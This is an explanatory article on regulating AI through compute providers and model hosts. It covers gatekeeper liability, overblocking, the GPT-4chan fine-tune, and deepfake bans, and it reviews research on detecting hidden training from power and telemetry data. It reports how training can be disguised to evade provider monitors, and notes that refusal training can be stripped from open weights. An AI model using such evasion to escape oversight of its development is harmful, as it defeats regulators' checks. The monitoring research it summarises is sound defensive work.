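# Governing AI through compute providers and model hosts instead of users

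## Who stands between an AI system and its users?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A rule can apply to the person who uses a system, for example by making it a crime to produce a certain kind of image, or to a company that person depends on. Very few users own the chips an AI system runs on, and fewer still trained the system, so several companies usually stand between the system and its user. A government can place duties on any of them.

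An intermediary is a firm whose service a user or developer needs to build, obtain or run an AI system, and which is neither the regulator nor the person whose conduct is at issue. Most of the debate concerns two kinds, compute providers and model hosts. A compute provider gives others access to AI chips in data centres, usually for rent, so many people call it a cloud provider. A model host stores model files that people upload and lets others download them. Hugging Face is the best-known general host, and Civitai specialises in image generators.

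### What a model is, and how people change one

A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which turn an input (a question, a photograph) into an output. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. Chips process many examples and repeatedly adjust the parameters until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it took, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Legislators have based rules on this number. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) cites the EU's AI Act, which adds duties for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. US export controls instead use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

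Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but inference continues for as long as anybody uses the model.

Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training that gives an existing model a new skill or style. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a notorious case from 2022 that shows how easy this can be. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He used the resulting model to post more than 30,000 times on the same board and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan, where visitors could download it with one click or try it out on the site. Hugging Face had no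 content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first proposed keeping the model up with more disclaimers and removing the try-out page, but the staff then decided to block access completely.

Kilcher needed no permission to fine-tune GPT-J because it is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, copy, alter and run its parameters, or weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main products, so DW calls their models closed. Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can change it. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. A downloaded model also lacks any filters that the developer runs separately on its own servers.

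### From the chip to the user

Suppose a small company wants to build an image generator. A chip designer such as NVIDIA and a manufacturer such as TSMC produce the hardware. A compute provider installs it in a data centre and rents it to the company for the training run. The company publishes the model's weights on a model host, where someone downloads them, fine-tunes them on nude photographs and uploads the altered version. Somebody else uses that version to build a phone app that "undresses" people in ordinary photographs. The app's owner can rent machines to run the model or pay an inference provider, a firm that runs models on its own machines and returns only the output, so the customer never has the weights. An app store distributes the app, a payment company collects the subscription, and a user runs the app on a picture of a classmate.

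| Actor | What it supplies | Once or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The hardware | Once, at the sale |
| Compute provider | Time on the hardware | Continuously, until the contract ends |
| Developer | The trained model | Once if it publishes the weights, continuously if it serves the model itself |
| Model host | A copy of the model file | Once per download |
| Inference provider | The model's outputs | Continuously, request by request |
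| App store | The app and its updates | Mostly once |
| Payment company | The transfer of money | Continuously, payment by payment |

When a compute provider closes an account, the customer's work on those machines stops the same day. Copies of a model that people have already downloaded still work after the host deletes the file, though, and those people can upload them somewhere else.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture so far of how many firms a regulator would have to deal with. The researchers started from 36 large model providers, searched for public documents about them month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract every business relationship the documents described. The cleaned network contains 4,520 organisations. Ties between companies are most concentrated in chips and computing power, where 740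 companies appear but the ties are as concentrated as if about 18 equal firms shared them all. For models, the figures are 1,204 companies and about 28. These numbers count documented relationships, so they are only a proxy for market share, and the researchers expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. The search also started from model providers and covered mostly English sources, so small hosts and obscure rental firms are under-represented. This gap matters because a user whom the big firms have turned away would presumably look among the small ones.

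The same dataset shows that the line from chip to user is a simplification, because many firms hold several roles at once and some relationships are circular. In one record, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business, so a company best known as a compute provider also distributes another company's models. Hugging Face was both host and inference provider when it let visitors try GPT-4chan on its site. In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, which by its count has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, for about $12.9 billion. The deal would make one company both a chip seller and the owner of the best-known site for finding models. It should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*.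 NVIDIA has committed in a securities filing to let users keep uploading and downloading the models they choose.

### Where the developer ends and the intermediary begins

OpenAI trains models and serves them to the public. When it refuses a request or closes an account, it controls its own product, much as a car maker might limit the top speed of its cars. Requiring OpenAI to make its models safer is therefore ordinary product regulation and a poor example of regulating intermediaries, even though OpenAI stands between the model and the user. The question about intermediaries arises when a firm has to act on what someone else built or intends to do.

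European law focuses mainly on the makers and users of AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the AI Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of the AI systems built on them, and the deployers who use those systems. Renting out machines or storing other people's files does not alone place a firm in any of these groups.

Companies that own both the laboratory and the data centre are harder to classify. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which makes the fullest case for using compute providers in regulation, argues that the duties should apply to these companies too, so that a technology company cannot avoid them by labelling its training runs as internal use. It excludes firms that only offer access to ready-made models. Closing the loophole seems right, but a company that checks its own laboratory is not a third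 party, so any benefit of having an outsider check the customer is lost.

There is also a reason to hesitate before making one party responsible for everything. Users know best what they will do with a system but may not know its weaknesses, while firms further up the supply chain know the weaknesses but cannot foresee the use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture, and that a law which puts the full burden on one party makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. A compute provider is an extreme example because it may have no idea what its customer's model is for.

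### What the law can ask of an intermediary

Most proposals and statutes draw on a short menu of duties:

- Identify customers. A know-your-customer check (KYC) establishes who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it intends, before the firm serves it.
- Keep records, for instance of how many chips a customer used and for how long, so that investigators can later connect an incident with a real person or company.
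- Verify claims. If a developer declares that its training run stayed below a legal threshold, the compute provider can compare the declaration with its own usage figures.
- Report to the authorities. A firm may hold its records until a warrant arrives, or the law may oblige it to announce every large training run unprompted.
- Refuse service to a customer who lacks a licence, fails the identity check or breaks the rules.
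- Remove files, which concerns model hosts and app stores above all.

Heim and colleagues divide the possible roles of compute providers into security (guarding models against theft and attack), record keeping, verification and enforcement. These duties depend on one another. Refusing a customer achieves little if they can come back an hour later under another name, so a duty to refuse service tends to bring a duty to identify customers. Every customer must then be identified, including the vast majority who have done nothing wrong.

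The size of that burden depends on whether the checks apply to training or inference. Checks on training involve a few large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that checks on inference must handle a large volume of small requests, many of them generated by software, and that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy.

### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

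Regulation is usually described as a relationship between two parties, a regulator that makes a rule and a target that has to follow it. In *Theorizing regulatory intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) add a third party between them and call the result the RIT model, for regulator, intermediary and target. They define an intermediary as a party that acts, directly or indirectly, "in conjunction with a regulator to affect the behavior of a target" (quoted in Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019, *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*).

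Airlines are a familiar example. The state wants to keep dangerous people off aircraft, but the airline has the passenger list and the staff at the gate, so the law makes it verify identities, keep records and deny boarding in specified cases. Banks do similar work against money laundering by identifying their customers, keeping records and acting to stop illicit transfers. Heim and colleagues use both examples to argue that duties on compute providers would not be a new kind of duty. They add that compute providers able to support the most advanced AI are far fewer than banks, which should make supervision easier.

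Much of the work on the scheme concerns a different sort of intermediary, so the comparison needs some care. Brès and colleagues write about auditors and certifiers, such as those who inspect fisheries for a sustainable-fishing label. Those inspectors chose the job, whereas an airline or a cloud company has it because its customers need its service, and it earns its money from the people it has to screen. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress how much depends on how intermediaries are selected and what goals they pursue. Firms that the state has drafted have an obvious goal of their own, which is to keep selling.

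Brès and colleagues also distinguish official intermediaries, whose role is backed by a recognised authority, from unofficial ones, which take up the work without a mandate. Hugging Face was an unofficial intermediary when it blocked GPT-4chan. Researchers were outraged and the chief executive was worried, but no regulator had told the company to act. Much of what hosts do about harmful models is also unofficial, so evidence about intermediaries is often evidence about companies' voluntary policies, and a legal duty might work better or worse.

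### Two ways to stop a fake nude

Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, illustrate the tradeoffs in choosing whom to regulate. One approach is to prosecute the people who make them. Someone has to discover the image and complain, and the police have to identify its maker, probably by searching phones and accounts, before a court can punish that person. This approach punishes someone who did wrong and leaves lawful users of image generators unaffected. But it does so only after the harm, one offender at a time, and the image may keep circulating whatever the court decides.

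The other approach is to make the tools hard to get. A law can require model hosts to delete models built for this purpose and app stores to remove the apps. This doesn't require searching users' phones, and if it works, the picture is never made. But deletion affects everyone who wanted the file, including a researcher who would have used it to train a detector. One Hugging Face user made roughly this objection when GPT-4chan disappeared, writing that "a model is a tool".

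The EU has moved some way towards the second approach, though its new law covers users as well as suppliers. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban covers placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. On the same day, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps from spreading. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the MEPs behind the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to go after the technology itself "instead of reprimanding platforms", but the Commission's letters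 suggest that it still expects to need the platforms' help.

On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible. The count comes from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, as reported by Politico and cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is much too short to judge any law, but enforcement may remain difficult because websites do not need an app store and some of these services may be outside the EU.

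Whether control through intermediaries reduces harm is a separate question from whether it coerces individual users less than rules aimed at them directly. Counting deleted files or closed accounts cannot show that harm has fallen, because of possible displacement, in which refused users move to another supplier or method that serves the same purpose. As for coercion, control through intermediaries replaces some arrests and searches with identity checks and refusals, which are milder for each person but reach many more people. It also encourages overblocking, where a firm turns away lawful users or content to avoid liability or cost. A cloud company can drop a customer without the hearing that a court holds before convicting someone, and the customer may never learn the reason.

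## What makes an intermediary a good point of control?

The law has long held some people liable for harm that others cause. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman, 2004) gives two American examples: a bar may be liable if it serves alcohol to a customer who then drives drunk and hurts someone, and a car owner may be liable for an accident that a borrower causes. The bar and the car owner could each have prevented the harm by refusing. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about when such a rule makes sense, and much of what they worked out applies to compute providers and model hosts.

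### Kraakman's four conditions

The usual starting point is Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). Kraakman uses the term gatekeeper liability for rules that penalise private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants with dishonest clients. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies the theory to the internet and quotes Kraakman's four conditions for such a rule. In plainer words, they are:

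1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose do not deter it.
2. The gatekeeper's own interests do not already lead it to prevent the misconduct.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

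Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since having to screen customers makes a firm harder for every customer to deal with.

Conditions 1 and 2 decide whether a government needs a gatekeeper. On the standard economic view, the penalty an offender expects should equal the harm done. If the police catch one offender in a hundred, a harm of $1,000 therefore calls for a penalty of $100,000. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, points out that people who copied music online were expensive to identify and often turned out to be teenagers or students who could not pay. The United States tried to punish them anyway with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which let prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works without seeking profit. But Congress did not add money to enforce it, and Zittrain reports that the law did not bring copying back down to its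 level before the internet. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is similarly hard to find and unable to pay much.

Condition 2 is easy to overlook. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan without any legal duty to do so, and a company that loses customers or reputation through harmful use may already do most of what a law would require. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) therefore first examines what motivates platforms to stop misconduct when they face no liability, and only then assesses what liability would add.

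The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software let people swap files directly with each other. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on how such software was distributed and used. Newer file-sharing networks often had no central website or service that a court could shut down. He expected regulators who lost these points of control to require software developers to write programs that someone could recall or modify after a user had obtained them. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty once people have downloaded them.

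Whether a firm meets condition 4 depends on how much it has to find out. Kraakman distinguished three roles. A whistleblower tells the authorities about suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone knows the client well enough to monitor and influence what it does. An accountant can be a chaperone because the job already involves learning the client's business. Zittrain doubts that the operator of an online bulletin board could be a chaperone for defamation, since it would have to judge whether the posts were true. A compute provider that compares a customer's name with a sanctions list is a bouncer, and the check takes little effort. A provider that has to decide whether a customer's biology model is meant for vaccines or weapons needs a chaperone's knowledge of the customer, which it usually lacks.

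Firms that cannot judge their customers might still be able to report them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, modelled on the rules against money laundering, that would require gatekeepers to tell regulators about any client conduct they suspect is wrongful. Gatekeepers could satisfy this duty by reporting alone, without refusing service. The duty would add to their existing liability. Customers could keep their service, but the government may hold a file on someone who has done nothing wrong.

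### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A second argument comes from the economics of accidents. Often several parties could have prevented a harm, and economists generally want responsibility to fall on the one that could have done so at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider. A Lawfare article that considers firms such as Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services explains the idea and warns that the least-cost avoider is hard to identify.

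Mann and Belzley applied the idea to the internet in 2005. In MacCarthy's (2010) summary of the reasoning, governments cannot easily find wrongdoers online but intermediaries can, because they are best placed to monitor their own systems. Mann and Belzley thought liability was especially promising for payment companies, because there are few of them and an illegal seller has trouble finding another way to get paid. They thought it was less promising where people could exchange material directly with each other. In line with Kraakman's second condition, they saw little to gain from liability for viruses and spam, since market pressure already seemed to be making intermediaries work on those problems.

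A firm can be technically able to stop something without being the least-cost avoider. Hamdani notes that online copying also depends on the makers of computers, browsers and modems, but would extend liability only to parties that can prevent misconduct at a reasonably low cost. In AI, an electricity company could end a dangerous training run by cutting power to the data centre, but this would also stop the work of every other customer in the building.

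The digital-rights group CDT (2012) argued that users should be responsible for what they do online and that intermediaries generally should not, because a firm that faces liability or high monitoring costs will discourage people from posting at all. Spier and Van Loo (2025) are more optimistic and think economics can show how to hold platforms accountable for harm while keeping their social benefits. They think this task is becoming more important as AI gives bad actors new opportunities. Both sides want to keep lawful uses, so much of the dispute is about how many of them an intermediary would refuse under a given rule.

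### Why a liable intermediary refuses too much

Suppose a model host earns $1 from an upload and faces a 1% chance of a $1,000 penalty for it, so its expected liability is $10. A well-informed host that isn't timid will still refuse the upload, even if the public would gain $50 from it, because none of the $50 goes to the host. If the $10 accurately measures the expected harm, the refusal costs society $40.

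Hamdani develops this point into an argument against strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Economists often favour strict liability because a court then needs to know only the size of the harm, and the firm, which knows its own costs, decides how much care is worthwhile. Hamdani does not find the common complaint that monitoring millions of users costs too much convincing on its own, because a firm can skip the checks and pay the damages if that costs less. He objects instead that the case for strict liability assumes that whoever pays for the harm also gets the benefits of the activity. This is true of someone who runs their own website, but not of the company that hosts it for a fixed fee.

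He illustrates this with photographs on a website. Each photograph is worth 200 to the website's owner, one in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph causes 1,000 in harm. Two screening technologies each cost 20 per photograph. Technology A finds half of the infringing photographs and never flags a lawful one. Technology B finds 60% of the infringing photographs but also removes 10% of the lawful ones. The table scales his figures to 1,000 photographs.

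| | No screening | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing photographs removed | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Lawful photographs removed | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Net value if the owner hosts the site and pays for harm | 100,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 |
| Cost to a hosting company that pays for harm | 100,000 | 70,000 | 60,000 |

An owner who bears all the costs and keeps all the benefits picks Technology A, which is also best for society. The hosting company picks Technology B because catching ten more infringing photographs saves it 10,000 in damages, while deleting 90 lawful photographs costs it nothing.

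Lowering the penalties would not help here, because no level of penalty makes Technology A the company's best choice. Even at half the penalty, or a tenth, the hosting company pays less in damages with Technology B than with Technology A, while the price of screening is the same. Once the penalty falls below a third of the harm, the company's cheapest option is not to screen at all. Hamdani concludes that lower penalties work only where the intermediary loses something with each item it removes, as an auction site does when it takes a percentage of every sale.

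For other firms he suggests that a regulator or a court should decide how much checking is enough. If the hosting company were liable only when it failed to use Technology A, it would spend 20 per photograph, owe no damages and have no reason to delete more. Similarly, a compute provider knows when it has done enough if a rule specifies which identity documents it must collect, but not if it has only a general duty to prevent misuse. The drawback is that the regulator or court has to know which technology is reasonable, and in AI that answer may change within months.

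This kind of overblocking also happens outside economic examples. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using Napster, a music-sharing service, on its network, and Yale immediately blocked the service. Yale itself had little to lose from blocking whatever lawful value the students got from Napster. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, a tenant of a mobile home park who was injured in a gang shootout argued that the landlord should not have rented to known gang members. The court refused to create such a duty. In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, it expected that landlords facing this liability would turn away anyone who might be in a gang, and even whole families if one member might be.

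Hamdani thinks competition for customers will stop firms from refusing too much in some markets but not in others. A university that gives students free internet access loses almost nothing by blocking them, while an auction site loses its commission. By this reasoning, compute providers and model hosts should have different incentives. A host that stores files for free gives up almost nothing when it deletes one, but a compute provider that turns away a large AI developer gives up a lot of revenue, so I would worry more about the provider checking too little than refusing too much.

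*Platform Safety* (Hua and Spier, 2023) also finds that the price consumers pay matters. In its model, platforms earn money from consumers and advertisers, and can take costly precautions that outsiders can't observe. When consumers pay a positive price, strict liability and negligence both lead to efficient precautions. But the paper models harm to a platform's own consumers, and the victim of a sexual deepfake is usually not a customer of the firm that hosted the AI model.

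Liability can also raise prices, since a liable gatekeeper will charge more to cover its risk, as Hamdani (2003) observes in *Gatekeeper Liability*. Wrongdoers may be willing to pay more than honest customers because they expect to profit from the wrong, so the higher price can drive out only the law-abiding. For a compute provider, a surcharge or a week of paperwork might deter a student project but not a well-funded criminal group, so screening has to identify the wrongdoers to be useful.

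### Rare offenders and false alarms

Wrongdoers are hard to pick out when they are rare. Two invented groups of customers can illustrate this, using a check that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent customers.

| | 1,000,000 customers, 100 offenders | 300 very large customers, 3 offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 90 | about 3 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 9,999 | about 3 |
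| Chance that a flagged customer is an offender | 0.9% | 48% |

The check is equally accurate in both groups, but the large one has a base-rate problem: offenders are so rare that even a 1% error rate among innocent customers produces far more false alarms than true ones. For true alarms to equal false ones among the million customers, the check could flag only about one innocent customer in 11,000.

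The number of alarms matters as well as their accuracy. If a person needs an hour to check each alarm, reviewing the small group takes less than a day, and reviewing the large group takes more than five years of full-time work. A firm with 10,000 alarms will be tempted to skip the review and refuse everyone flagged, more than 99% of whom will be innocent.

This is a strong argument for checking only the largest users of computing power. Heim and colleagues aim their proposal at customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, who are few enough for a human to review each case. The 1% offender rate is only an illustrative assumption. If none of these customers are offenders, every alarm is false, but there are still only about three to investigate. But this approach misses any harm that takes little computing power, including most of the work of an app that undresses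 people in photographs.

### Six features to look for

Kraakman's conditions, the search for the least-cost avoider and the problem of excessive refusal point to six features of a good intermediary:

1. Users need the service. If most of the people who do the harm never deal with the intermediary, it cannot stop them.
2. Few substitutes exist. A substitute could be another firm, a service abroad, a computer at home or an older model that does the job well enough.
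3. The intermediary can tell harmful from lawful use. Hamdani regards this, and not the technical ability to block, as the key issue in every case of internet providers' liability.
4. Refusal can be reversed and service withdrawn. The firm can cut off a customer when new evidence appears, and can restore the service of someone it refused by mistake.
5. It has reason to comply, whether from fear of penalties, concern for its reputation or a wish to keep a licence.
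6. It lies within reach of the law, so that a government can inspect it and punish it.

The fourth feature is the ability to correct both mistaken acceptances and mistaken refusals. A compute provider can undo a mistaken acceptance, but a model host usually cannot. A mistaken refusal does less harm when the customer can regain access within a day than when the decision is final and unexplained.

A badly designed rule can take away a firm's reason to comply. In the 1990s Prodigy, an early online service, presented itself as family-friendly and removed objectionable messages. In 1995 a court ruled that this made it a publisher, responsible for defamatory posts on its boards. Its competitor CompuServe had won a similar case in 1991 because the court believed, wrongly in Zittrain's account, that the company could not screen uploads in advance. Firms could see from the two cases that it was safer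 not to screen posts. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996, but the same danger arises whenever a firm becomes liable for what it knows about a customer and can avoid finding out.

Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on adoption by several countries, because AI developers could otherwise move to places with less oversight. A national rule can therefore fail even when every domestic firm complies, if foreign firms offer a substitute.

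### A simple model of prevention

The following formula shows how some of these features combine. It is only illustrative, and the numbers below are invented.

Share of harm prevented = d × r × (1 − s)

Here d is the share of harmful use that passes through the intermediary, which depends on how much users need the service. The intermediary recognises and refuses a share r of that use, depending on its ability to recognise harm and its willingness to act on it. A share s of the refused users find an adequate substitute, depending on the supply of alternatives, including those outside the law's reach.

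An intermediary would prevent about 65% of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) if it handled 90% of harmful use and refused 80% of that, and only 10% of the refused users found an alternative. The figure would fall to 7% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2) if it handled 70% of harmful use and refused half of that, and 80% of the refused users found an alternative.

Better detection would prevent little additional harm at the second intermediary. Recognising every harmful user would raise the share prevented only from 7% to 14%. Halving the share who find a substitute, from 80% to 40%, would raise it to 21% even without better detection. As long as 80% can go elsewhere, even an intermediary that handled and recognised all harmful use could prevent no more than 20% of the harm. When substitutes are this easy to find, a government may do better to extend a modest duty to more firms than to demand perfect screening from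 one. If only one of ten similar hosts has to remove a model, nearly everyone can get it from the other nine, but if all ten have to, users need a host abroad, a private copy or some other method.

The formula treats all harmful users as equally dangerous, which probably overstates how much harm the intermediary prevents. In the first case, if the 10% of refused users who find a substitute are the most determined and would cause half of the refused group's harm, the share prevented falls from 65% to 36%. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the benefit of delay. Someone who needs three months to find another supplier does no harm with the system in the meantime, and some people will give up when the easy option disappears. The number of refused users who switch suppliers has to be measured.

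The formula leaves out innocent users, who are also harmed by a shortage of substitutes. If the only suitable compute provider refuses a researcher by mistake, the researcher has nowhere else to go, just like an offender. *The New Gatekeepers*, which examines how regulators make large firms inspect and punish the companies they deal with, warns that a poorly designed arrangement of this kind creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". How often firms wrongly refuse people is again an empirical question, but the right to an explanation and a quick appeal matters most when a customer has no alternative.

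## What can a compute provider see and stop?

Someone who rents AI chips gives the provider a name and a way to pay, then runs their own software. The provider doesn't normally inspect that software, so it has to judge a computing job from the outside. Heim and colleagues think a provider can learn a good deal this way about a job's size and type, but very little about its purpose. Their proposal covers only frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, and the few customers large enough to build or run one. They call it a conceptual model and say parts of it need more legal and technical work before anyone could adopt it.

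### Four roles for the provider

Security is the least controversial of the four roles because customers want it too. It matters to the scheme because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model anywhere, out of reach of the other controls. Providers already guard their buildings, update the software built into their machines and keep customers' data separate. Heim and colleagues think these measures protect a careful customer from most opportunistic attackers but not from state-backed hackers, so they would set stricter standards for providers that can train a frontier model.

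Record keeping adds little work, because providers already store most of the information for billing. The records help investigators after an incident, and a government could also use them to track how the use of computing power is changing. Heim and colleagues would mostly leave the records with the provider until the regulator has legal grounds to ask for them, but think a very large training run might justify automatic reporting.

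Verification takes more effort. If a developer claimed that it had used its chips to train several small models, but usage figures suggested one large model that it should have reported, the provider would ask for an explanation. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks for less risky work and possibly continuous monitoring for riskier work.

Closing a customer's account is technically easy, since the provider controls the machines. The provider can also pause one job, reduce the number of chips, or refuse to start a large job until the customer proves that it notified the government. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification. The police may know something about a customer whose usage looks normal, and a mismatch in the records may deserve a fine instead of a closed account. They would also let developers appeal. Stopping one particular model is much harder, because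 the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model is running.

### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what information they collect. The table simplifies their results. A cluster is a group of machines linked so that they can work on one job.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
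|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

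Billing data are the most reliable information a provider has, because a customer can't train on 30,000 chips while paying for 300. The customer's identity is much less certain. A wealthy customer can rent chips through a company that exists only on paper, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking. A bank that does this looks for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the customer, and may commission an intelligence report.

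### Telling training from inference

A workload is a single computing job, and workload classification means working out what type of job it is. The crudest method uses only the details of the customer's order. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network for three months probably wants to train a large model.

More precise methods rely on differences in how training and inference load the chips. Only training updates the model's parameters, after each batch of examples. In a large run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle in step, exchanging results between calculations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this makes the power draw rise and fall about once a second. Inference has no such regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

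Some apparent differences between training and inference are unreliable signals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers numerical precision, roughly the number of digits a chip keeps in each calculation. Developers have trained large models at low precision, although training is sometimes assumed to need more precision than inference. Checking whether the weights in memory change would be a more direct test, but that method would take up to three years to develop, according to the same paper.

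Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider could classify jobs in practice. The provider would list the few hardware set-ups it sells that could train a frontier model, and run known jobs on them to learn what each type of job looks like. It would then check the identity of every customer who wants one of those set-ups and ask what they plan to run. Software would compare the job with the customer's declaration, and staff would follow up the uncertain cases.

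The best evidence when they wrote was that classifiers could distinguish ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy on a data set of more than 3,000 jobs. They did not think this settled the matter, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested the narrower question of whether a chip is training. The study took nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Its classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training. A provider that checked 1,000 honest inference jobs would therefore have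 about 31 false alarms to investigate.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2% on types of disguise that were new to it, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones. A provider can adjust how readily the classifier raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider, which does not want to bother paying customers.

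Software collects these readings, so they are more trustworthy when the customer rents the machines than when it owns them. A customer that rents does not control the software running beneath its own, but an owner could falsify the readings unless the chips had some protection against tampering. Researchers have therefore tried sensors that an outsider could control, for use in data centres that developers own.

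Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's parameters. They also tried four ways of disguising training. A classifier trained without examples of the disguise being tested still detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

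Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, presents a system that learns what the customer's declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it doesn't need to guess how training might be disguised. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the recording of declared work it learns from contains training, the system can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

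Evidence for detecting training at the scale of a whole facility still comes from simulations. In simulation, Kimpson, Baker and Graham's method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a single power meter, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a day, it also detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. But the method detects a rhythm in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

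None of these experiments measured a real cluster of thousands of chips, the only kind Heim and colleagues' proposal covers. The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's tests had eight chips. Detection might well be easier in a large cluster, where the customer has fewer ways to explain an enormous synchronised job, but that is a guess. For a provider, the more useful result is perhaps that hiding makes training less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%, and in small experiments the facility-level disguise required 93–267% more computation to train a model to the same standard.

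### What it cannot see

With a perfect classifier, a provider could tell that a customer is training a model but not what the model is for. Heim and colleagues call checks on the code or data inside a job "detailed workload verification". Such checks could show, for example, whether a developer used a particular data set or ran a required safety test. Providers cannot currently do this without reading confidential material, and Heim and colleagues consider routine access of that kind unacceptable.

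Hardware may eventually make it possible to verify a fact about a computing job without revealing the rest of it. Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where code can run without the machine's owner being able to see or change it. The chip can then confirm, for example, which data set the job used while keeping everything else secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also proposes putting meters in such an area, so that a regulator could trust the count of how much work a chip had done. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

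Even a reliable proof about the data would not reveal the customer's intentions, so the provider could not act as what Kraakman calls a chaperone.

### Counting the operations

Size is the thing a provider can measure best. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer's chips performed:

Operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

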